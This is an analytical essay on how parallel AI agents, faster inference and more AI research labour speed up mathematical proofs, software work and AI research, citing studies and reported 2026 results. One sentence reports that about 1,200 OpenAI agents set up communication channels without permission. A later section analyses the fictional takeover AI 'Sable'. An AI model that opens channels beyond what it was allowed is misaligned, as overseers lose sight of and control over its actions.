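The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved the graph conjecture in one hour, after being told to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Scientific American quotes a mathematician's guess that AI will keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If that's right, a problem's reputation for difficulty doesn't reliably indicate how much reasoning it needs.

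Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis led to the zeta-function result. In a first session, Claude tried 650 ideas without success. An employee who isn't a mathematician then told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating its subagents. His later input was mostly variations on "keep going". The work raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

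People had more influence on the Navier–Stokes run, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier problems. After the Euler result, it moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. It also passed the most useful ideas between groups of agents and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

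The quantum-computing result settled a question that had been open since the late 2000s. It rules out a class of large quantum speedups on random inputs, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof during the third day, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026) reports that AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof, and that one researcher reviewed the paper.

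In the longest run in the table, the agents had to translate into Lean a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic, they worked largely on their own for eleven days, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

We can't infer running times from the publication dates of two of November's biggest results. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 102 days after the company described Claude's failed attempt. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann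 hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

The table includes only successes. Agents have presumably run for days and found nothing on many more problems, so the table can't be used to predict how long the next hard problem will take.

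Claude wrote 31 million tokens over its two sessions on the zeta function. Even if all of them came from the second session, its 60 or so subagents together averaged only about 240 tokens per second, roughly what five streams produce at ordinary speeds. Most of the subagents therefore can't have been writing most of the time. They also ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks, and some had to wait for others to produce a proof before they could review it.

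The Navier–Stokes agents seem to have written almost without pause. They produced about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. If there were 10,000 agents throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens at an average of 41 per second, which is close to the standard output speed of a commercial model. At 750 tokens per second, each agent could have written the same amount in just under five hours, if its tools were fast enough and OpenAI had enough fast hardware for all 10,000.

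## What many copies working in parallel can replace

One of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents working alone would have needed about a century to write what the whole team wrote in 88 hours. But the team couldn't do everything one agent could have done in a century, because no agent could build on a result until another had reached it.

How much time extra copies save depends on what they work on. Copies with unrelated tasks need nothing from one another. If the copies all attempt the same problem, they need a way to recognize a right answer. If they split a problem between them, each must be able to finish its part without the others' results.

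### Unrelated tasks

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

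If every attempt took three hours, one agent would need 500 days to work through all 4,000 problems, while 4,000 agents would need three hours. With enough chips, ten times as many problems would still take three hours. Running more copies can therefore fully replace faster inference for the collection as a whole, although each attempt still takes three hours.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

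1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 250 attempts succeeds is 92%. All 250 can run at once, so the wait is about as long as for a single attempt.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts help, using models that are now old. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

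All 250 attempts failed on 44% of the problems. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model had little or no chance on many of the unsolved problems, and running more copies on those mostly repeats the failure.

Brown and colleagues use the term coverage for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They found that coverage c often roughly follows

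c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative, so c approaches 1 ever more slowly. A curve of this shape through the two SWE-bench figures would reach 90% only after almost 900,000 attempts. That is a long way to extend a curve from two points, but it suggests how quickly the returns shrink.

In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if something can pick out that attempt. Software tests can do this for code, and Lean can do it for formal proofs. Word problems from the MATH benchmark have no such checker. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama 3 8B on these problems from 100 to 10,000, the share with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

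Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, 10,000 votes make it almost certain that the wrong answer wins.

Stronger agents also have trouble choosing the best of several results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes agents that build machine-learning systems. When three of them ran in parallel, their best result was better than a single agent's, but the one they chose to submit was about as good as a single agent's.

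Sometimes a simple rule is enough to choose among the copies' answers. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that taking the shortest of several answers matched or beat voting on difficult benchmarks. If all the copies start together and write at the same speed, the shortest answer is finished first, and the software can stop the other copies. The user then also waits less than they would for a typical single attempt.

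### One long chain or several short ones

A developer could also spend the same amount of computing on a single longer chain of thought. Studies from 2025 disagree about whether this works better than running chains in parallel. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent chains that voted with fewer chains that built on earlier attempts, using five open models and the same number of tokens for each method. Building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations.

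*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens per question, several parallel chains of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than a single chain repeatedly prompted to wait and think more.

The two studies compared parallel chains with different kinds of serial thinking. A model that has to continue after reaching an answer may only second-guess itself, while one that starts from an earlier attempt has something specific to improve. The value of serial thinking also depends on the task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where models had to carry out long procedures step by step, voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B, but a chain of thought with the same number of tokens helped a great deal.

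Combining serial and parallel thinking can work better than either alone. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a small model writes several chains of reasoning in parallel, then draws on all of them to write one answer. A single chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, but the combined method kept improving and beat majority voting by 4.3% on average. Merging chains could also help with programs and documents, where voting is little use because two good answers are rarely identical, but *ParaThinker* did not test this.

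These comparisons hold computing equal, but not time. At 54 tokens per second, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes about five minutes, while eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens each take 37 seconds. A developer in a hurry might therefore choose the short chains even when the long one is slightly more accurate.

### Different parts of one problem

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) gives an everyday example of work that divides cleanly, with one agent watering a garden while another goes shopping. Its test case, planning routes for robots that can collide, is harder to divide. Even if each agent finds the shortest route for its own robot, the robots may still crash into each other. When parts interact, improving each one separately may not improve the whole.

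Even when work is divided cleanly, there is a limit to how much adding copies can speed it up. If n copies can share a fraction p of the work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/((1 − p) + p/n). When 90% of the work can be divided, ten copies make the job 5.3 times faster and a thousand make it 9.9 times faster.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. In independent teams, software simply joined the agents' answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work, and in decentralized teams the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, and their members also exchanged some messages directly. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each team member could do less than an agent working alone.

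The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

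Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The figures for command-line tasks and software repairs are rough, because each configuration had only 20 problems.

The logs from the two extreme cases help explain the difference. When a team analyzes a company, one agent can read regulatory news while others study official filings and operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on the grid and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to do the crafting and two more to unnecessary jobs, researching the recipe and checking an inventory that everyone could already see.

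Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Messages used up much of the fixed budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the total for a team of n agents roughly followed

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts 157 turns for ten agents. Kim and colleagues concluded that teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little of a fixed budget for reasoning.

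### Teams of a thousand

That limit doesn't apply to a developer who can add computing power along with more copies. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between one and 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild existing programs by observing the programs' behavior. On the five hardest tasks in their benchmark, the average share of hidden tests passed rose from 19.3% for one copy to 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128.

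The test with 1,024 agents covered only one of these programs, the document converter pandoc. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, but the next 896 agents added only 4.1 points.

Larger teams also got results sooner. On pandoc, the 128-agent team had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check. The 32-agent team took an hour, the eight-agent team took an hour and a half, and the single agent hadn't reached 30% after two hours.

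The biggest teams took a long time to start. To reduce competition for the same work, Zhan and colleagues launched one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that. At the half-hour check, the 128-agent team had only about 60 agents running. The 1,024-agent team didn't have all its agents running until about an hour and 45 minutes in.

A comparison from mathematics is less controlled. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents repeated the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The original run, with dozens of agents, took 11 days. The repeat was about nine times faster. A factor of three came from needing only a third as many tokens, thanks at least partly to a newer model and to 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The other factor of three came from writing more tokens per second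 in total, with more than ten times as many agents.

If all 1,000 agents ran throughout, each averaged about 19 tokens per second, less than a third of Claude Fable 5's output speed, so they must have spent much of their time on something other than writing, such as running Lean or waiting for work.

The Navier–Stokes agents kept communication overhead low by sending messages infrequently. According to OpenAI, they sent 2.7 million messages in total. If there were 10,000 agents throughout, each sent a message roughly every 20 minutes and wrote about 48,000 tokens in between. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", so few organizations could afford to run such a team.

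The most token-efficient team size can be much smaller than the fastest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

### The costs of cooperation

Coordination can make a team slower than a smaller one. In an invented example, a job takes one agent 100 hours, a team can divide 90 of them, and each agent adds six minutes of coordination. The time in hours is then

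T = 10 + 90/n + 0.1n

Thirty agents finish in 16 hours, but 300 take more than 40.

*Passing on what an agent has read* can be quick, but much of the content gets lost. The billion-token company archive would take one stream nine hours to read. If 1,250 copies of GPT-6 Astra split it up, each could read its 800,000 tokens in about 25 seconds and write a 500-token summary in about ten. A coordinator could then read all the summaries in about 20 seconds. The whole job would take about a minute, but each summary would contain one token for every 1,600 that the copy read.

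A copy may also not know which of its facts matter to the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favored the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

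Copies working in parallel can produce conflicting work that has to be reconciled. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a single agent running on an open model met all the requirements for a program 96% of the time. When separate agents each handled one requirement without communicating, their combined work met all the requirements only 32% of the time. Having the agents work one after another restored the quality but made the work serial again.

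Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the final program. The drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to cooperate instead of relying on clever prompts, so the results for older models may overstate the problem.

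*Duplicated work* is a particular risk for copies because they tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents in an early version of the game experiment started at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Zhan and colleagues had each agent announce what it was working on and what had failed, so that others could try something else. Agents can also set up communication channels like this without permission. According to the evaluator METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so in July 2026.

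Anthropic explains that the first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of the dependencies between theorems, which let any agent see which theorems were ready to prove.

Good software can also prevent unnecessary waits. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) proposes a design in which agents leave results in a shared workspace and never wait for a particular agent, so a stalled agent doesn't block the others. But if a proof needs a lemma that nobody has proved yet, the agents can only try to prove it or work on something else.

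Repeated attempts help less when copies make the same mistakes. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only if attempts fail independently, but copies with the same weights and similar prompts may all fail for the same reason. Giving them different instructions can reduce this problem. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. At least one side was bound to fail, but because the groups worked in parallel, the agents didn't have to spend days on the wrong answer before trying the other.

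Having others check the work helps too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams of agents working independently succeeded 37.0% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for teams with an orchestrator and 46.6% for single agents.

### Sable's 14,000 years and 30 days

Sable is the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note from the makers of a video adaptation, quotes the main passages. Sable thinks in vectors of 16,384 numbers instead of words. It runs on 200,000 graphics chips for 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds, and each chip produces 100 vectors per second:

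100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion vectors

To convert this into human time, Yudkowsky and Soares count each vector as one English word and imagine a person who thinks 200 words per minute for 16 hours a day. That is 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year, so a trillion words take about 14,000 years, the book's figure. Using the exact product instead of a trillion gives about 16,400 years.

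Now suppose each step depends on the one before. The longest possible chain is

100 × 57,600 = 5.76 million vectors

By the same conversion, that is 30 days of human thought. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a vector might be worth more than a word. At ten words per vector, both figures grow tenfold, to about 140,000 years and 300 days.

The larger figure applies to work that Sable can divide, such as searching a million files for security flaws or trying many approaches to a proof, and the smaller one applies to reasoning in which every step depends on the last. Most difficult projects need both kinds of work, and even a small serial part can account for most of the total time. If a project would take a person a century and all of it can be divided, Sable finishes in about six minutes. If 1% of it is serial, that part alone is a year of human thought and takes Sable about eight days.

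Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that a crowd isn't the same as a genius by describing Sable as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than like 200,000 people talking. If copies could share memories directly, they would avoid much of the information loss that comes from summarizing and have less reason to repeat one another's work. Kim and colleagues also expect that sharing internal activations could make cooperation much more efficient than exchanging text.

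Shared memory doesn't remove the serial limit. A copy can't remember a conclusion that no copy has reached yet, so the longest chain in 16 hours is still 5.76 million vectors. To share everything, each chip would also have to take in 20 million vectors per second from the others, more than 600 times the number of tokens GPT-6 Astra reads per second. Sable would probably have to select what to share, and a copy might then miss something it needed.

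Today's systems are closer to many separate copies working in parallel, so AI in Context changed Sable into separate copies that reason in tokens. It argues that a scenario can be risky without the book's more advanced design.

Thirty days is also a long time to think without distraction. The Navier–Stokes agents settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. By the book's conversion, counting a token as three quarters of a word, they did about 1,400 years of thinking in total, but each did only about 51 days.

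## Waiting for tools, experiments and training runs

Faster output shortens only the time a model spends writing during a task. In the Cerebras test that Er reported in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol produced output up to 14 times faster but completed the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of office work, only 5.6 times faster.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of where the rest of the time went. With S = 5.6 and s = 14,

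1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14

which gives p ≈ 0.88. On this estimate, output took about 88% of the original time, and everything else, such as running tools, took 12%. Even infinitely fast output could make the tasks only about 8.7 times faster. A second 14-fold increase on top of Ultrafast would make them only about 1.5 times faster, because the other work already takes up about two-thirds of the remaining time.

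These figures are approximate because 14 is a maximum. If Ultrafast averaged ten times the standard speed on these tasks, p would be 0.91 and the limit would be about 11.5.

### How agents divide their time

Agents vary widely in how much time they spend on tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that running the model took 71–98% of the total time on a set of benchmarks, leaving 2–29% for everything else, including tools. Other studies found much longer waits for tools. *SPORK* (2026) timed agents on database queries and web research, and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) timed them on programming and on answering questions from stored documents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026)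 covers ten kinds of agent, including one that operates a desktop computer and one that does machine-learning research.

The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to each share. It gives the speed-up if the model took no time and the tools ran at their old speed.

| Work | Time spent on tools | Speed-up with an instant model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 16% | 6.3 | *SPORK* |
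| Web research | 37% | 2.7 | *SPORK* |
| Programming benchmarks | 39% | 2.6 | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Developers' everyday requests | 60% | 1.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Questions about stored documents | 62% | 1.6 | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Operating a desktop | over 70% | under 1.4 | Chang and colleagues |
| Machine-learning research | 90% | 1.1 | Chang and colleagues |

These shares depend on the model as well as the tools. Chang and colleagues point out that the same agent can spend most of its time on either, depending on which is slower. Some figures also reflect the testers' choices. For example, the database tools behind the first row had a simulated delay of at least two seconds.

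In Zhu and colleagues' logs, tool calls that lasted over a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the total tool time. The average request took 4.3 minutes, of which the model spent 1.7 minutes writing, but the median request took only 38 seconds and hardly used tools. A model 14 times faster would cut the average request to about 2.6 minutes, while many of the short requests would speed up far more. Web research showed a similar pattern in *SPORK*'s tests, where the median tool call took 1.2 seconds but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

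Better software could remove some of these delays. In the programming tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes, setting up the agent and its isolated workspace took 31–48% of the total time, more than all the tool calls together. An operator could prepare workspaces before the tasks arrive. Chang and colleagues reduced total search time by 19.3% by reusing stored results when an agent repeated a search. Developers have had little reason to make most of today's tools faster because they built them for people, who rarely notice a half-second delay.

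People took longer to respond than any of the tools. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, waiting for the user's next message took up 92% of an average session, though that figure includes sessions that people left open for days. An agent with a long task and permission to work alone would avoid most of these waits.

### What thinking can't replace

In his post on The Technium, Kevin Kelly objects to "thinkism" mainly because better software can't speed up a living cell. He anticipates the reply that an AI could simulate the experiments. People can run a simulation of a cell as fast as their computers allow, he argues, but they have to test it against real cells, and those tests can go only as fast as the cells do.

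In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests treating intelligence as economists treat any other input, by asking how much, and how soon, more of it would help with a given task. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison of intelligence to pilots, who are little use to an air force that has run out of planes.

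Amodei lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells, animals and machines take time to respond.
- The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics without a bigger collider.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People make laws, follow habits and sometimes refuse to cooperate.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

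Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. He forecast that biology would still need five to ten years to make what would otherwise be 50 to 100 years of progress. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, thinks people and institutions will slow progress more than Amodei expects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later described a model that takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, but said the physical world or other software might hold it back.

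The three main replies to Kelly are that a better thinker may need fewer experiments, may be able to simulate some of them, and can run many at once. How much time each of these saves depends on the experiment.

### Putting a gene into bacteria

Suppose a biologist wants bacteria to produce a modified protein and already has the pieces of DNA. A routine version of the procedure goes as follows:

| Step | Typical time |
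|---|---|
| Join the pieces of DNA | 1 hour |
| Get the DNA into *E. coli* cells and let them recover | 1.5 hours |
| Grow colonies on a plate | 16 hours |
| Grow a larger culture from one colony | 14 hours |
| Extract the DNA | 0.5 hours |
| Have it sequenced to check for errors | 24 hours |

The steps other than design take 57 hours in total. If an AI does the design in one minute instead of the three hours a biologist would spend, the whole round takes about 57 hours instead of 60.

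Biology sets part of this time. A visible colony contains at least about ten million cells, so a single cell has to multiply through about 23 doublings to form one. *E. coli* doubles every 20 minutes at best, so this takes nearly eight hours. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that can double in about ten minutes, would halve that. The rest of the 57 hours depends more on equipment, delivery and working hours, and a well-run automated laboratory could cut much of it.

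Needing fewer experiments can save far more time than thinking faster. Five consecutive rounds take about 12 days. If a better designer needs only two rounds, the work takes less than five days. This is Yudkowsky's argument about needing fewer observations, applied to a laboratory.

*Running many at once* also works well here. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so with a robot, testing 96 designs takes little longer than testing one. This can replace several rounds of testing if the right design is among the 96, but not if the biologist has to see the first results to know what to try next.

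Simulation can rule out some designs, such as proteins that are unlikely to fold properly, before any lab work begins. But biologists can't yet simulate even *E. coli* reliably. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, hundreds of its genes have unknown functions, and nobody can predict how a combination of mutations will affect the whole organism.

Simulating a disease is harder still. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that tumors send chemical signals to distant organs before they spread, so neither protein models nor cells in a dish capture this process. Researchers still need living animals with growing tumors, and those experiments often take weeks or months. Forethought therefore expects mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than drug development or particle physics.

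### Experiments in AI research

Kelly's objection applies to AI research too. The experiments are computer programs, but many involve training a model, which can take anything from minutes to months.

The length of a training run depends mainly on how much arithmetic it needs. Reading one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each active weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes about six operations per weight per token. A run with N active weights and D tokens, on G chips that each do C operations per second, therefore takes roughly

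t = 6ND/(GC)

The first three rows of the table use this formula for Nvidia H100 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of their theoretical maximum. The last row gives the actual time DeepSeek reported for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, on similar chips.

| Run | Active weights | Tokens | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 100 million | 2 billion | 8 | 6 minutes |
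| Overnight test | 1 billion | 20 billion | 8 | 10 hours |
| Larger test | 10 billion | 200 billion | 256 | 33 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 | about 54 days |

Researchers can't rely on the quick tests alone, because some changes that help small models hurt large ones. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas describes testing an idea on models of several sizes and checking whether the gains follow a steady trend. Researchers still have to guess which trends will hold. A commenter estimates that before companies adopt a new training method, they usually test it with at least a hundredth of the final run's computing. An idea may therefore go through tests that take minutes, a night and then days, and still have to wait for the next big training run.

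Using more chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Training updates the model's weights in sequence, each time starting from the weights the last update produced. DeepSeek-V3's run had roughly 240,000 updates of about 20 seconds each. Extra chips can make each update faster, but the chips then have to exchange more data, as they do when a model generates text. Developers can also make fewer updates with more text in each, but beyond a certain size, adding more text barely reduces the number of updates needed.

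Much AI research, such as writing faster code for chips, building better tools for agents and testing existing models, doesn't involve training a large model. Even so, the research agent that Chang and colleagues measured spent 90% of its time running experiments, on tasks that could last several hours.

Faster output can shorten some experiments. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. This claim comes from a product announcement and includes no measurements. A faster model can't fit several ten-hour training runs into a day, so the gain presumably comes from experiments that are mostly model output, such as testing an agent, or from batches that ran overnight only because people had no time to prepare and study more than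 one a day.

Faster inference can also speed up reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out many attempts before each update. But training a new generation of models may still take months, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes.

### Whether scarce chips limit abundant researchers

Suppose an AI company suddenly has a million AI researchers as good as its human staff, but no extra chips for experiments. Its research could become twice as fast or a hundred times as fast, depending on how well thinking can substitute for experiments.

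Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. In a restaurant where every dish needs an hour in the oven, extra cooks soon have nothing to do, so the elasticity between cooks and ovens is low. If the cooks can switch to salads, it is higher. For computing and researchers, the elasticity σ is the percentage by which companies increase computing per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, adding more of one while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling.

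In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses a standard formula for this:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the speed of progress in AI software, K is computing power for research, and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. All three are 1 today. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives the resulting speed-ups.

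| σ | ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson was answering a post by Epoch AI, which pointed out that economists have estimated σ at 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could make it only about six times faster.

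Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of computing to staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave opposite answers.

The first model treats all research computing alike. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased computing per employee by a larger factor than its relative price fell. This gives σ = 2.58, so computing and researchers are good substitutes.

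The second model assumes that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies kept shifting their spending toward computing, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. This gives σ = −0.10, a negative value that makes no sense in the model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

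We can't tell from these data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

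Davidson, writing a few months earlier, gave several reasons to expect a higher ceiling than Epoch AI's comparison implies:

- Most economic estimates cover small changes over short periods. Over longer periods, businesses reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of σ come out closer to 1. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize their research in days or weeks.
- The estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times faster progress.
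- When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability.
- Researchers could design better experiments, stop failing runs early, or improve AI in ways that need little computing.

Davidson also answers the argument that only near-frontier experiments count. The world can run far fewer of them than it could ten years ago, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts strongly against treating the number of near-frontier experiments as a hard limit. It is weaker evidence about the future, because companies also hired many more researchers over the same period.

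Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of computing hardly matters at first but may matter a great deal later. In the table, ten times the thinking gives a 2.8-fold speed-up if ρ is −0.2 and a 3.2-fold speed-up if ρ is 0. With unlimited thinking, the speed-up is 32-fold if ρ is −0.2 and has no limit if ρ is 0. Davidson sees a 10–40% chance that software improvements will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware.

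The formula can also underestimate how much faster research could go. A comment on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* imagines a world where Bob, an average employee who thinks ten times slower than normal, does all AI research. If people in that world set K and L to 1 and applied the same formula, they might conclude that billions of superintelligences could go only about four times faster than Bob, even though researchers in our world already go much faster than that.

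The ceiling depends on the formula's starting weight on computing. Davidson uses one half. With ρ = −0.4, reducing that weight to one fifth raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 56. Nobody has a good way to measure the weight, so a ceiling calculated from σ alone isn't very informative.

Besides chips for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor for the work that AI can't do, chips to run the AI researchers, chips for training, and data as possible bottlenecks. More thinking may help relieve some of these shortages but be limited by others.

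### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to get around the lack of data with a thought experiment comparing three imaginary companies that have the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
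| Their quality | Median at today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Relative to their thinking speed, the chips are 50 times slower than they would be for human researchers.

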